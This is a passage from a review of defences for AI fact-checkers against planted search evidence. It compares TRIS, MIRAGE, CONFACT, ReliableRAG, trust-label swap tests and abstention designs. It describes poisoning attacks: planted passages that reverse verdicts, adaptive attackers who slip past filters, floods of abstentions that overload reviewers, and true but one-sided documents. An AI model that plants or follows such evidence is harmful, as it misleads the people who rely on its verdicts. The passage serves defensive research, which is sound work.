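| Attack success, no defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
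| Correct answers under attack, no defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

Almost all the benefit on Natural Questions came from the check for repeated wording, which by itself reduced attack success from 67% to 4%. The headline result is therefore specific to attacks that repeat wording. Using a different encoder from the retriever's was central to the design, but the researchers report that switching to the retriever's own encoder made no measurable difference.

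They also tested an attacker who knew how TRIS was built and whose passages no longer triggered the wording check. With the first two filters on, attack success rose to 32% on Natural Questions and 44% on HotpotQA. Turning on the memory check as well lowered attack success on Natural Questions to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. They did not test an attacker who also knew which encoder TRIS used for grouping, or the thresholds at which it removed a passage, and they call this the most important remaining gap in their evaluation.

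The memory check can also do harm. Turning on all three filters raised the original attack's success from 3% to 9% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA, because the model sometimes removed good passages that didn't match its own answer. On ten questions about events after its training, the model had no answer of its own and removed nothing. That is the right behaviour, but it means the check can't protect against false news. The check is a further problem for a fact-checker, because retrieval is partly meant to correct the model when it is wrong.

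Bin Munir and colleagues use "clean accuracy" to mean the share of correct answers during an attack. Their main comparison has no run with the filters on and nothing planted, so how much the filters harm answers to ordinary questions remains unknown. The similarity filter alone removed about 17 of 50 passages per question on Natural Questions. Most of these must have been honest, because only five were planted.

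### Checking whether sources agree

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement between individual statements instead of whole passages. It splits the retrieved passages into sentences and uses a small model to find sentences from different sources that support or contradict one another. It also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked sentences. It then favours sentences that other sources support and drops those that create conflict, giving a little extra weight to retrieval rank and a rough rating of the website.

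As a final check, the system discards everything it retrieved and answers from the model's memory if too many contradictions remain or the surviving sentences come from too few websites. The design assumes that true statements recur across sources while false ones conflict.

Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on four sets of questions that need long answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to insert factual errors into retrieved passages while changing as little else as possible. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well evidence supports the statements in each answer.

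| Retrieved passages | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, MIRAGE | GPT-5-mini, no defence | GPT-5-mini, MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 | 82.7 | 83.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 | 54.4 | 80.5 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 | 37.7 | 73.7 |

Unlike most of the other studies, this one measures whether the defense does harm when no passages are altered. In that case, the final check rejected the evidence for 12.8% of questions, yet the average score didn't fall. When all passages were altered, it rejected the evidence every time, so the model answered essentially from memory and scored 78.0, close to the 75.9 it scored with no retrieval. When half were altered, the check still rejected the evidence for 51.4% of questions. Memory is a good substitute on these benchmarks, but it would be useless for a claim about last week's council vote. A fact-checker with this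 design should abstain when it rejects the evidence, rather than answer from memory.

The study also tested RobustRAG beyond the range of its certificate, by altering half the passages. RobustRAG then scored lower than the undefended system on three of the four question sets when GPT-4o-mini answered, but higher on all four when the smaller model Qwen3-8B did.

MIRAGE's large gains may come largely from how the researchers made the errors. They altered passages one at a time, so two false versions would often disagree with each other as well as with the truth. An attacker who wants a particular verdict will make every passage support the same false claim. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may treat coordinated misinformation as trustworthy when it is repeated across sources, but they didn't test an attacker who knew the defence and planted consistent passages on several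 websites. Fact-checkers need that test most, because Gemini 3 Flash endorsed an invented brand more often when several planted pages agreed.

Honest disagreement between sources could also trigger a check that treats contradiction as a sign of bad evidence. A system with this check might reject the results for many of the CONFACT claims that have search results on both sides, including some where one side is plainly more reliable. The text of the passages is often not enough to tell which side is more reliable.

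## Judging sources as well as passages

Suppose one passage about Harnwick begins "According to the council's official minutes" and reports a ban. Its writer could have invented that opening. If the system downloaded another passage from the council's own website, it has a record of where that text came from, and the writer of the first passage can't change that record. The verifiers in the ADMIT tests had no such record to use.

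### Credentials in the text and provenance on record

Provenance, the record of where a passage came from, is useful against planted evidence only if the system collects it independently of the passage.

| Question | What a passage can claim | What the system can check |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | "Official minutes of Harnwick council" | The address the page came from, and who controls that domain |
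| When? | A date printed on the page | When the system or a web archive first saved the page |
| How reliable is the publisher? | "Award-winning local news" | Outside ratings, published corrections, how its earlier reports turned out |
| Did it copy another source? | "Our reporter has learned" | Links, news-agency credits, shared wording, which version appeared first |

The claims in the middle column take an attacker no effort to make, and they can mislead a model. A single official-looking page made Gemini 3 Flash recommend an invented brand in about a quarter of cases.

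Reliability and copying have to be judged together. If a source is right with probability r on a yes-or-no question, its report favours its answer by

r / (1 − r)

to 1. A newspaper that is right nine times in ten therefore counts 9 to 1. Two independent newspapers that are each right three times in four count 3 × 3, which is also 9 to 1. But if one of those two copied the other, together they count only 3 to 1, and the better newspaper should win.

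The system should save these details when it downloads a page and keep them in fields that the page's text can't alter. The details also have to stay attached when the system splits the page into passages, or the verifier may count four extracts from one article as four sources. Even perfect provenance shows only where a text came from, so the council's minutes could be authentic and still record the vote wrongly.

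### Adding publisher ratings to conflicting search results

Ge and colleagues tested whether information about publishers helps when search results disagree. They built their dataset, CONFACT, from claims that earlier fact-checking datasets labelled clearly true or false, leaving out claims from social media because search engines have trouble finding them. They saved the top ten Google results for each claim. GPT-4 then judged three times whether each page supported or refuted the claim: from the web address alone, from the text, and after writing out its reasoning. They used the majority judgment, and 611 claims had results on both sides. Human annotators then examined pairs of opposing pages, and the 287 claims whose evidence they also judged to conflict formed a smaller set.

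The annotators were poor judges of credibility. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news outlets, had flagged 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, and the annotators rated about 70% of those as trustworthy. If people who have read the page often can't spot unreliable publishers, a verifier that reads only an extract will probably miss them too.

The experiments used three 2024-generation open models. For each claim, the system chose five paragraphs and the model answered yes or no. Ge and colleagues used MBFC's information at different stages to remove unreliable sources before ranking, adjust the ranking, or describe each paragraph's publisher to the verifier. The table shows accuracy and macro-F1 on the 287 claims. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for true and false claims, so a system can't do well on it by always giving the same answer.

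| Use of publisher information | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 / 63.8 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.0 / 67.9 |
| Remove unreliable sources | 69.3 / 63.0 | 77.7 / 67.8 | 76.3 / 68.2 |
| Adjust the ranking | 67.3 / 60.5 | 73.9 / 61.7 | 73.5 / 64.1 |
| Describe each publisher to the verifier | 72.8 / 66.5 | 78.4 / 68.1 | 78.4 / 69.8 |
| None, one vote per paragraph | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 | 82.9 / 49.1 |

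Accuracy is misleading here because 236 of the 287 claims are false. A program that always answered "no" would score 82.2%, which beats every row except the last, and that row is barely better. Its two scores together imply that voting recognised only two of the 51 true claims. Ge and colleagues blame voting's weakness on misinformation outnumbering good reporting. Another likely cause is that many paragraphs don't settle a claim when read alone, and a model that can only answer yes or no may then say no.

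Describing the publishers to the verifier worked best, but the gains were small. Llama got eight more claims right out of 287, Mistral seven and Qwen two. Ge and colleagues mention a 10-point gain in F1 for Llama on the larger set of 611, but the largest gain on that set is about three points when the prompts differ only in the publisher descriptions.

Removing sources made almost no difference, and adjusting the ranking made every model worse. The ranking method adds a credibility score to the relevance score:

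s = relevance + β × credibility

A reputable page that barely mentions the claim can therefore displace a less reputable one that addresses it directly. Ge and colleagues also suspect that reducing a detailed description of a publisher to one number loses too much information.

Ratings didn't help people much either. Four language-technology researchers judged a sample of 20 claims and were right 49.5% of the time without publisher information and 50.3% of the time with information from MBFC. They often answered "unsure". The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to expect a rating to settle most disputes.

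Nobody planted evidence in CONFACT, and a planted page on a site that MBFC has never rated would have no description of its publisher. These results therefore can't show how much publisher information would reduce the reversals in an attack like ADMIT.

### Scoring statements from the model's own knowledge

In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested planted documents using questions that need facts from several documents. Their system judges individual statements instead of whole pages.

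1. A language model breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Donald Duck, creation year, 1934).
2. A second model gives each statement a credibility score from 0 to 10. It considers whether the subject and object exist, then whether the stated relation between them is true.
3. The system combines the credibility score with the statement's relevance to the question, giving 40% of the weight to relevance and 60% to credibility. It keeps the highest-scoring statements.
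4. Another model links these statements into chains, adding one at a time until a chain seems to answer the question. The system follows several chains at once and keeps the most probable.
5. The answering model reads either the statements in the best chains or the documents they came from.

The score in step 2 does not depend on who published the document. The scoring model relies on what it learned in training, so it has the same weakness on recent events as the memory checks in TRIS and MIRAGE.

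Jiang and colleagues also ran an "ideal" version that automatically scored every Wikipedia document 10 and every planted one 1, which is equivalent to having perfect information about where each document came from. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 questions per dataset that Llama 3 8B answered exactly right. In every row except the first, one planted document was added to each question's 10 or 20 genuine ones.

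| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, nothing planted | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary RAG | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Credibility scores in the prompt, ideal | 48.4 | 30.7 | 20.1 |
| ReliableRAG, ideal | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| Low-scoring documents removed, model's scores | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG, model's scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |

One planted document cut ordinary RAG's accuracy on HotpotQA by 31 points, and telling the model which documents to distrust restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. ReliableRAG did even better, but it also beat ordinary RAG by 22 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA without any planted documents. Much of its advantage on that benchmark must come from answering multi-step questions better, which has little to do with false evidence.

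With the model's own scores, ReliableRAG did 10 to 16 points worse than the ideal version. The gap roughly shows how much reliable provenance would help such a system. On HotpotQA, ReliableRAG with the model's own scores beat the much simpler method of removing low-scoring documents by less than two points.

The scoring model was also better at judging whole documents than single statements, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.67 (0.5 is guessing), even though the method is based on scoring statements. The comparison is a little unfair because the test counted high scores for true statements in planted documents as mistakes. Still, the result suggests that builders should try judging documents first.

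### When a label changes the verdict

Giving a verifier source ratings creates a new risk that it will follow the ratings instead of reading the evidence. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured this in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. They gave a model passages labelled with the source's name and a trust level of high, medium, low or unknown. The model returned a verdict, a confidence level and a yes or no on whether it needed more evidence. They then swapped the "high" and "low" labels, left the evidence unchanged, and asked again. Because they had removed randomness from the model's output, any difference came from the labels.

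In their view, labels should affect confidence and the request for more evidence, while the text alone should decide the verdict. The labels affected the models' confidence and requests for evidence as they should in 49 of 50 comparisons, but they also changed the verdict fairly often. One claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and two passages from the agency's website gave figures of 5,396 and 5,872. The model answered "supported" when the label was "high" and "not enough information" when it was "low".

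Some of the models were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on examples and gets rewards for good answers. The table shows how often the swap changed the verdict on AVeriTeC claims, counting only claims on which the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap. The rows marked "with swapped labels" show the proposed remedy.

| Model | Any change of verdict | Reversals between supported and refuted |
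|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with swapped labels | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with swapped labels | 14.7% | 3.0% |
| Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking agent | 20.3% | 2.6% |

The reward depended on the correct verdict, format and citations, not on trust labels. But among the 311 training claims, every one with a low-trust source was false, so an agent could earn rewards by treating a low label as a sign of falsehood. This can't fully explain the larger model's behavior, though. If the model had learned to answer "refuted" whenever it saw a low label, reversals should have gone up, but they went down. The increase in verdict changes came entirely from switches to or from "not enough information".

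Whether all these changes are errors depends on a debatable rule. When sources disagree, a better source should count for more, and that should sometimes change the verdict. A verifier that never let labels change the verdict would give a page from an unknown site the same weight as the council's minutes, which is what someone planting evidence wants. Su and colleagues reply that the verifier already expresses doubt by lowering its confidence and requesting more evidence. This works only if the surrounding system acts on those signals, and in their test no further search took place.

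Reversals are much harder to defend. For the trained 4-billion-parameter model, 74% of reversals occurred on claims with high-trust sources and no low-trust ones. The swap lowered all the high labels, so the other side gained nothing, and the reasonable responses were to keep the verdict or withhold it. Withholding a verdict is also defensible for the relabelled ICE passages.

The remedy is to show the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped ones, and reward it for giving the same verdict both times. On the smaller model, this significantly reduced the rate of verdict changes in four of six settings, by a relative 7% to 35%, without reducing accuracy. It also helped when the researchers removed all the labels, a condition the model had not seen in training. But it didn't reduce reversals, and on the larger model it had no detectable effect on verdict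 changes. Su and colleagues suggest that the larger model's training may have been too gentle, since its learning rate was a quarter of the smaller model's.

Stating the rule in the prompt made matters worse, raising the rate for the trained smaller model from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all the changes were to or from "not enough information". The prompt also included an instruction to ask for more evidence when only low-trust sources were available, so the model was partly doing as instructed. All these models are small, and a builder using a larger one would need to repeat the swap. The test is easy to run because it needs no new passages.

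### Where source ratings go wrong

Reputable outlets make mistakes, and a rating describes an outlet's whole output, not a single story. A national newspaper with an excellent record may have based its Harnwick story on one phone call, while the town's weekly had a reporter in the room. A fact-checker should therefore treat a rating as evidence but not as decisive, and should give more weight to a source with direct access on the point it witnessed.

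Many honest publishers have no rating. Su and colleagues labeled sources using a hand-made list of about 150 domains, then MBFC's ratings of about 6,100, then a rule for .gov and .edu addresses. They labeled everything else "unknown", which would probably include both Harnwick newspapers. Treating "unknown" as "low" would punish new and local publishers. But an attacker's new website would also be unknown, so someone has to check how long the site has existed, who runs it and whether other outlets have relied on its reporting, although a patient attacker can fake some of that.

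A language model can do this research automatically, with mixed results. Ge and colleagues had one look up unrated publishers and describe them. When the verifier saw these descriptions beside the passages, accuracy on the 287 claims was up to about two points higher than with MBFC's information alone. When the system used the descriptions to remove sources, Llama's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 64.5%. Because the descriptions come from web searches, an attacker could also plant pages that praise the planted site.

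Source ratings reflect the judgments of the people who make them, which is one reason Su and colleagues don't want ratings to decide verdicts. They rate news agencies "high", mainstream news "medium" and all social media "low", and a reasonable person could object to any of these. Anyone who builds a fact-checker has to make such choices, but can publish them and measure how much the verdicts depend on them. One way is to check the same claims again with another organisation's ratings and see which verdicts change.

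A trusted site can also carry other people's content. A university's address covers student pages as well as research, and a newspaper's may cover advertisements and readers' comments. Conversely, a trusted publisher's content can appear on another site. One passage in Su and colleagues' data came from perma.cc, which stores copies of web pages, and was labelled "unknown" regardless of who had published the original. Labels should therefore describe the author and the section of the site where possible. On Wikipedia, the publisher's name doesn't help, because honest and planted sentences share it. The page's edit history is more useful because it shows which account added a sentence and when.

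### An approved list or the open web

Builders can avoid some of these problems by having the fact-checker search only approved publishers. An attacker would then gain nothing by setting up a new website, and would have to get a false passage onto an approved site or mislead one of its reporters.

A list of trusted publishers limits coverage. It might not include the Harnwick newspapers, and it would leave out many of the places where rumours start, such as Scoopertino, the satirical site behind the Sean Connery letter. Human checkers often need those places to refute a claim.

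CONFACT found that removing unreliable sources changed accuracy very little. This is a rough guide to what an approved list would do, but the test was much looser than such a list because it removed only sources described as unreliable and apparently kept unrated ones.

Whether the open web or an approved list of sources is the better choice depends on how often attackers target the service. In an invented example, the open web yields a refutation for 50% of false claims and the list for 30%. When a claim is targeted, a planted passage reaches the verifier 80% of the time on the open web and 10% with the list. If 20 of 1,000 false claims are targeted, the list keeps planted passages from the verifier on 14 more claims than the open web does, but finds refutations for 200 fewer. If 500 are targeted, it keeps planted passages out on 350 more claims and still finds 200 fewer refutations.

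Those two kinds of harm aren't equal, because a lost refutation should lead to "not enough information", while a planted passage can lead to a false "supported". A service that publishes its verdicts automatically might accept losing 200 refutations to avoid a few false "supported" verdicts, but one that assists human checkers probably wouldn't.

A compromise is to search the approved list first, turn to the open web only if the list doesn't settle the claim, and record which search produced the verdict. Most claims that reach the open web will be ones with little coverage, where a planted page competes with the fewest other pages. A verdict that rests only on unlisted sources therefore needs more caution than other verdicts.

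### What developers say their models should do

A builder who uses a commercial model also inherits its developer's rules, and the two best-known sets take different approaches. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgment over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Applied to search results, that approach would largely leave the model to decide how much to trust a doubtful website. This helps with sources like an unrated local newspaper, which a fixed rule might dismiss. But Anthropic also accepts that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, which matters here because planted evidence is meant to manipulate the model.

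OpenAI has more formal rules about who can instruct the model. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Retrieved text has no authority. The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, tells the model to treat any instructions inside tool outputs as information, as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a 2025 version, the model ignores untrusted data by default.

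That rule targets prompt injection. "Harnwick banned leaf blowers in 2021" is a statement rather than an instruction, so a model can obey the chain of command perfectly and still believe it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has broader guidance that is more relevant to planted evidence. It lists trying to avoid factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much a publisher's record should count against three pages that agree with one another.

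Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Models from one developer can differ widely. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record, while GPT-5.4 almost ignored the records. A builder who wants the council's minutes to outweigh an unknown website has to put that rule into the system and retest it whenever the model changes.

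## Deciding what an automated verdict may be relied on for

Developers who have tested a fact-checker and added defences still have to decide what its verdicts may be used for. One service might use them to sort a newsroom's inbox, and another to tell millions of readers that a story is true. An error rate that is tolerable for sorting an inbox could do serious harm when the verdicts are published.

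### What "supported" establishes

When a fact-checker labels the Harnwick claim "supported", we learn that one model, given one set of passages and instructions, judged that the passages supported the claim. To conclude that Harnwick really banned leaf blowers, a reader has to assume several more things:

1. The system checked the claim the person actually made, with the right town, year and meaning of "ban".
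2. If evidence against the claim exists, the search found it.
3. The passages come from the publishers they name, and nobody planted them.
4. Passages that agree are independent, or the model allowed for copying.
5. The sources are right and up to date.
6. The model weighed the passages sensibly, and its label matches its conclusion.

An attacker can break several of these at once with a false page that misstates its origin, agrees with the attacker's other pages and pushes the minutes out of the results. The written explanation does not replace checking, because verifiers can justify reversed verdicts just as convincingly.

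Even without an attacker, the reliability of "supported" depends on which claims people submit. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether a post was true. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. They also cite earlier counts in which 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes's were "true" or "mostly true". The table applies these proportions to a hypothetical system that always answers "supported" or "refuted" and is right about 85% of true claims and 85% of false ones.

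| Share of submitted claims that are true | "Supported" verdicts that are right | "Refuted" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 41% | 98% |
| 29% | 70% | 93% |
| 51.4% | 86% | 84% |

The system is 85% accurate in every row, but when the mix of claims resembles PolitiFact's, most of its "supported" verdicts are wrong. The 51.4% is Grok's own judgment, so the true share may differ. A builder should measure accuracy separately for each type of verdict, using the mix of claims the service will receive.

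### How an average hides a targeted failure

Suppose a service checks 10,000 claims and gets 85% of them right. An attacker plants evidence about 100 of those claims and reverses 40% of the correct verdicts among them. That rate is close to GPT-4o's average in the ADMIT tests with one planted passage in ten. Of the 85 correct verdicts, 34 become wrong. Accuracy on the targeted claims falls from 85% to 51%, but overall accuracy falls only to 84.66%.

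In general, if a is the original accuracy, t the share of claims targeted and r the share of correct verdicts reversed among them, then

overall accuracy after the attack = a × (1 − t × r)

as long as the targeted claims start out with average accuracy and the attack doesn't correct any mistakes. When t is small, even a completely successful attack barely changes the average. With r at 100%, overall accuracy in this example would still be 84.15%.

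Routine monitoring would probably miss the attack. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 10,000 claims is about 0.36 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.34-point drop the attack causes. If staff recheck 500 verdicts at random, they can expect to find about 75 ordinary errors and only one or two of the reversals. An attacker chooses which claims to target, so the 34 reversals might all concern one candidate in the week before an election.

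### Reporting a conflict instead of settling it

When a verifier's evidence includes both the Harnwick minutes and a false report, it can report that the sources disagree, or it can abstain. Either is better than a false "supported" verdict, but models often resolve such conflicts without disclosing them.

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small Alibaba model, questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers. With the ordinary prompt, the model acknowledged the conflict in 10.9% of answers. When the prompt asked it to report any disagreement, it did so in 35.3% of 1,500 answers, or about 40% excluding answers that were cut off.

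Assefa and Cho could tell from the model's internal activity which document it was about to follow, and they found a separate, weaker signal for whether it would mention the conflict. By altering that activity, they got the model to acknowledge the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where the prompt alone had failed, but it still gave a one-sided answer in 56. This intervention requires access to the model's internals, and they demonstrated it only on the 0.8-billion-parameter model.

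Prompts also did little for larger models in a test by Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*. Their method splits an answer into separate statements, compares each statement with every document, and calculates

conflict score = statements with documents both for and against them / all statements

The models wrote short reports on 100 subjects from documents that disagreed. A lower score is better, because no document should contradict a statement that acknowledges both sides. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 0.513 with a plain prompt and 0.502 with detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts. Qwen3-32B got slightly worse with the instructions, going from 0.539 to 0.558. The score may understate the benefit of instructions, since a balanced sentence such as "the minutes record a rejection, but a website reports a ban" can count as two conflicting statements.

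Giving a model specific feedback about the conflicts in its answer worked better than giving it a general instruction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the feedback raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.0%, while the general instruction raised it to 86.8%. On questions where the method detected a conflict, Gemini used the feedback to correct 37 of 50 wrong answers, but it also changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini gained less, correcting 16 answers and getting 8 wrong that it had originally gotten right.

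In one case, the model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents described chewing it as illegal too. Someone who plants evidence is trying to cause this kind of change.

A model also needs to recognise what kind of disagreement it has found. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts examine the search results for 458 questions. A good answer presents the debate if the results reflect differing opinions, uses the newest if some are out of date, and disregards any source that is misinformation. Models given a standard prompt responded correctly to 59% to 68% of questions. On questions with conflicting opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded correctly to 36.2%, but to 73.3% when it first classified the disagreement.

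Even that model, the best of the five tested, classified only 65.3% of the disagreements correctly. If a verifier mistakes planted evidence for a difference of opinion, it will present a false report as one side of a debate, as some chatbots did with Pravda. Only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, too few to show how often that would happen.

### Building abstention into the system

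Some designs take the decision to abstain away from the model that writes the answer. In *EVIDENTIALRAG*, by Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), a smaller model reads each passage and divides its belief among the possible answers, keeping some back as "don't know". The system combines the passages one at a time. For two passages, K is the total belief they put on incompatible answers, multiplied together pair by pair, and h is the product of their two "don't know" shares. The default setting gives

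uncertainty = h + 0.6 × K

Below 0.35 the system answers directly, from 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains the disagreement, and from 0.65 it abstains.

The order of the search results can determine whether the system tells the user about a conflict. As an invented example, suppose the system assigns a belief of 0.8 to "refuted" based on the minutes and 0.8 to "supported" based on a planted report, leaving 0.2 unassigned each time. Then K is 0.64, h is 0.04 and uncertainty is about 0.42, so the system reports the conflict. If an equally strong planted report comes third, uncertainty falls to 0.22 and most of the belief goes to "supported", so the system gives the false verdict without mentioning the minutes. But if both planted reports come before the minutes, uncertainty is 0.47 and the system reports the conflict.

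Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions whose retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory. They mainly compared it with Corrective RAG, an earlier system that checks retrieval quality before answering.

| System | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted statement | Conflicts stated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
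| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

EvidentialRAG did much better than ordinary RAG, but over a third of its answers still contained an unsupported or contradicted statement. It was selective about abstaining. On questions that need several documents but involve no conflict, it abstained 5.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG.

Raising the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 lowered the system's abstention rate to 28.4%, as expected, but it also lowered the rate of unsupported statements to 32.1%. Usually, a system that abstains less makes more unsupported statements, so builders should set the thresholds on local data rather than rely on the defaults.

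### When an attacker wants no verdict

Abstention is safer than a false verdict, but it can still serve an attacker who only needs to prevent a refutation.

An attacker can also use abstentions to overload human reviewers. Suppose a service receives 10,000 claims a day and abstains on 4% of them, or 400, and its staff can check 500. If planted evidence causes another 200 abstentions each day, the backlog grows by 100 claims a day, and claims that nobody targeted also wait longer.

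The service can limit this damage by giving priority to claims that are spreading fast, and by leaving a human-reviewed verdict in place until a person has examined the new evidence. When it abstains, it can also show what it found. "We could not settle this" gives the attacker most of what they want, but readers have good reason to doubt the rumour if they are told that the council's minutes record a vote against the ban and that two unrated websites report a ban.

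### True evidence from one side

Suppose someone publishes accurate reports that Harnwick's council drafted a ban, that residents petitioned for it and that a committee recommended it, but none of the reports mentions the final vote. A verifier that reads only these reports might answer "supported". Filters for false text and checks on publishers would find nothing wrong, because every statement is true and every source is genuine.

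In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much true but one-sided documents can shift answers about public controversies. They added such documents to a collection and put 210 questions on 42 topics to Claude Opus 4.8. Their stance score, from −1 to +1, is the share of answers that support a position minus the share that oppose it. When the added documents made up 6.4% of those on a topic, the score was +0.115 if they favoured the position and −0.129 if they opposed it. The table shows the results at 18.9%.

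| Defence | Added documents favour the position | Added documents oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction to weigh both sides | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced set of passages | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The percentages are shares of the documents on a topic, and the share among the five documents the model read may have been much higher. Two annotators checked 252 of the 588 added documents and eventually accepted all 252 as verifiable, properly sourced and one-sided.

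Changing the evidence to a balanced set of two passages in favour, two against and one neutral worked much better than an instruction, which can't supply missing arguments. That balance is sensible when a question has no accepted answer, but it would be a bad rule for the Harnwick claim. It would reserve two of the five places for reports of a ban that never happened, and planted pages would be the obvious candidates to fill them. A fact-checker therefore has to separate contested questions from factual ones before it balances the evidence, and the results from Cattan and colleagues suggest that models often get this distinction wrong.

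For a factual claim, the remedy is to search for the fact that would decide it, which here is the result of the vote. If the system can't find that result, the right verdict is "not enough information", no matter how many true passages point towards a ban.

### A fair comparison with people

Automated verdicts should be compared with what people would otherwise get, which is often no check at all. A professional can spend days on one political claim, while Grok typically replies within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests on X for fact-checks from Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. Other versions of the paper give somewhat lower counts, but no newsroom could answer even a tenth of these requests.

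People also disagree about verdicts. Wack and Warren report that Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With only 188 posts, each figure could easily be off by seven points, so the similar rates don't establish that Grok 3 matches the fact-checkers. Another version of the study shows a wider gap in the fact-checkers' favour, and agreement is only a rough guide to who is right.

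Automation may help most by confirming that accurate posts are true. Fact-checkers rarely publish a verdict of "true", and a review of 67 experimental papers, cited by Wack and Warren, found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news.

The comparison is less favourable when someone plants evidence. In the *Synthetic Web* test, a false article at the top of the results misled GPT-5 far more often than it misled people. An attacker who finds a weakness in one widely used verifier can also mislead all its users at once, whereas two newsrooms that check the same rumour may make different mistakes. A good automated system may well be better than no check on ordinary claims, but that doesn't justify trusting it as much on claims that somebody has a reason to target.

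### Sorting claims for human fact-checkers

The evidence best supports using the system for triage, where a wrong verdict wastes time before it misleads anyone. The system can group duplicates, collect sources and suggest which claims to check first. It shouldn't close a claim, since an attacker could then hide a false story by getting it labelled "supported". Whatever the verdict, staff should see claims that are spreading fast or could do serious harm, along with a random sample of the rest.

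The verdict may also influence the person who reviews it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgments instead of showing people the AI's advice first. A newsroom can apply this by having checkers record a provisional view before they see the verdict.

A newsroom should also test what to show its human checkers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged answers extracted by an AI system, 30% of which were wrong. Some people had the original document, some the three most relevant passages, and some an AI-written explanation. The study recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence, and how often they accepted the AI's answer. A newsroom could repeat the study with planted passages in the evidence.

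### Answering the public directly

Millions of people already use chatbots this way. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X integrated it.

Grok's answers often give users little to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it responded to, though it called another 20.0% mixed. An AI model sorted the answers into these categories, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

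Asking a second chatbot offers limited protection. In a sample of verdicts that Perplexity could resolve, its answers matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary claims, but if both systems search the web, the same planted page can mislead both.

Breaking news is harder, because there may be few reliable reports to find. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties during the conflict, when recycled war footage and AI-generated videos of strikes filled social media.

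Wrong verdicts affect readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) gave people ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts on 40 political headlines. *Beyond AI advice* reports that the model identified 90% of the false headlines but was unsure about 65% of the true ones and mislabelled another 20%. Its verdicts didn't significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones.

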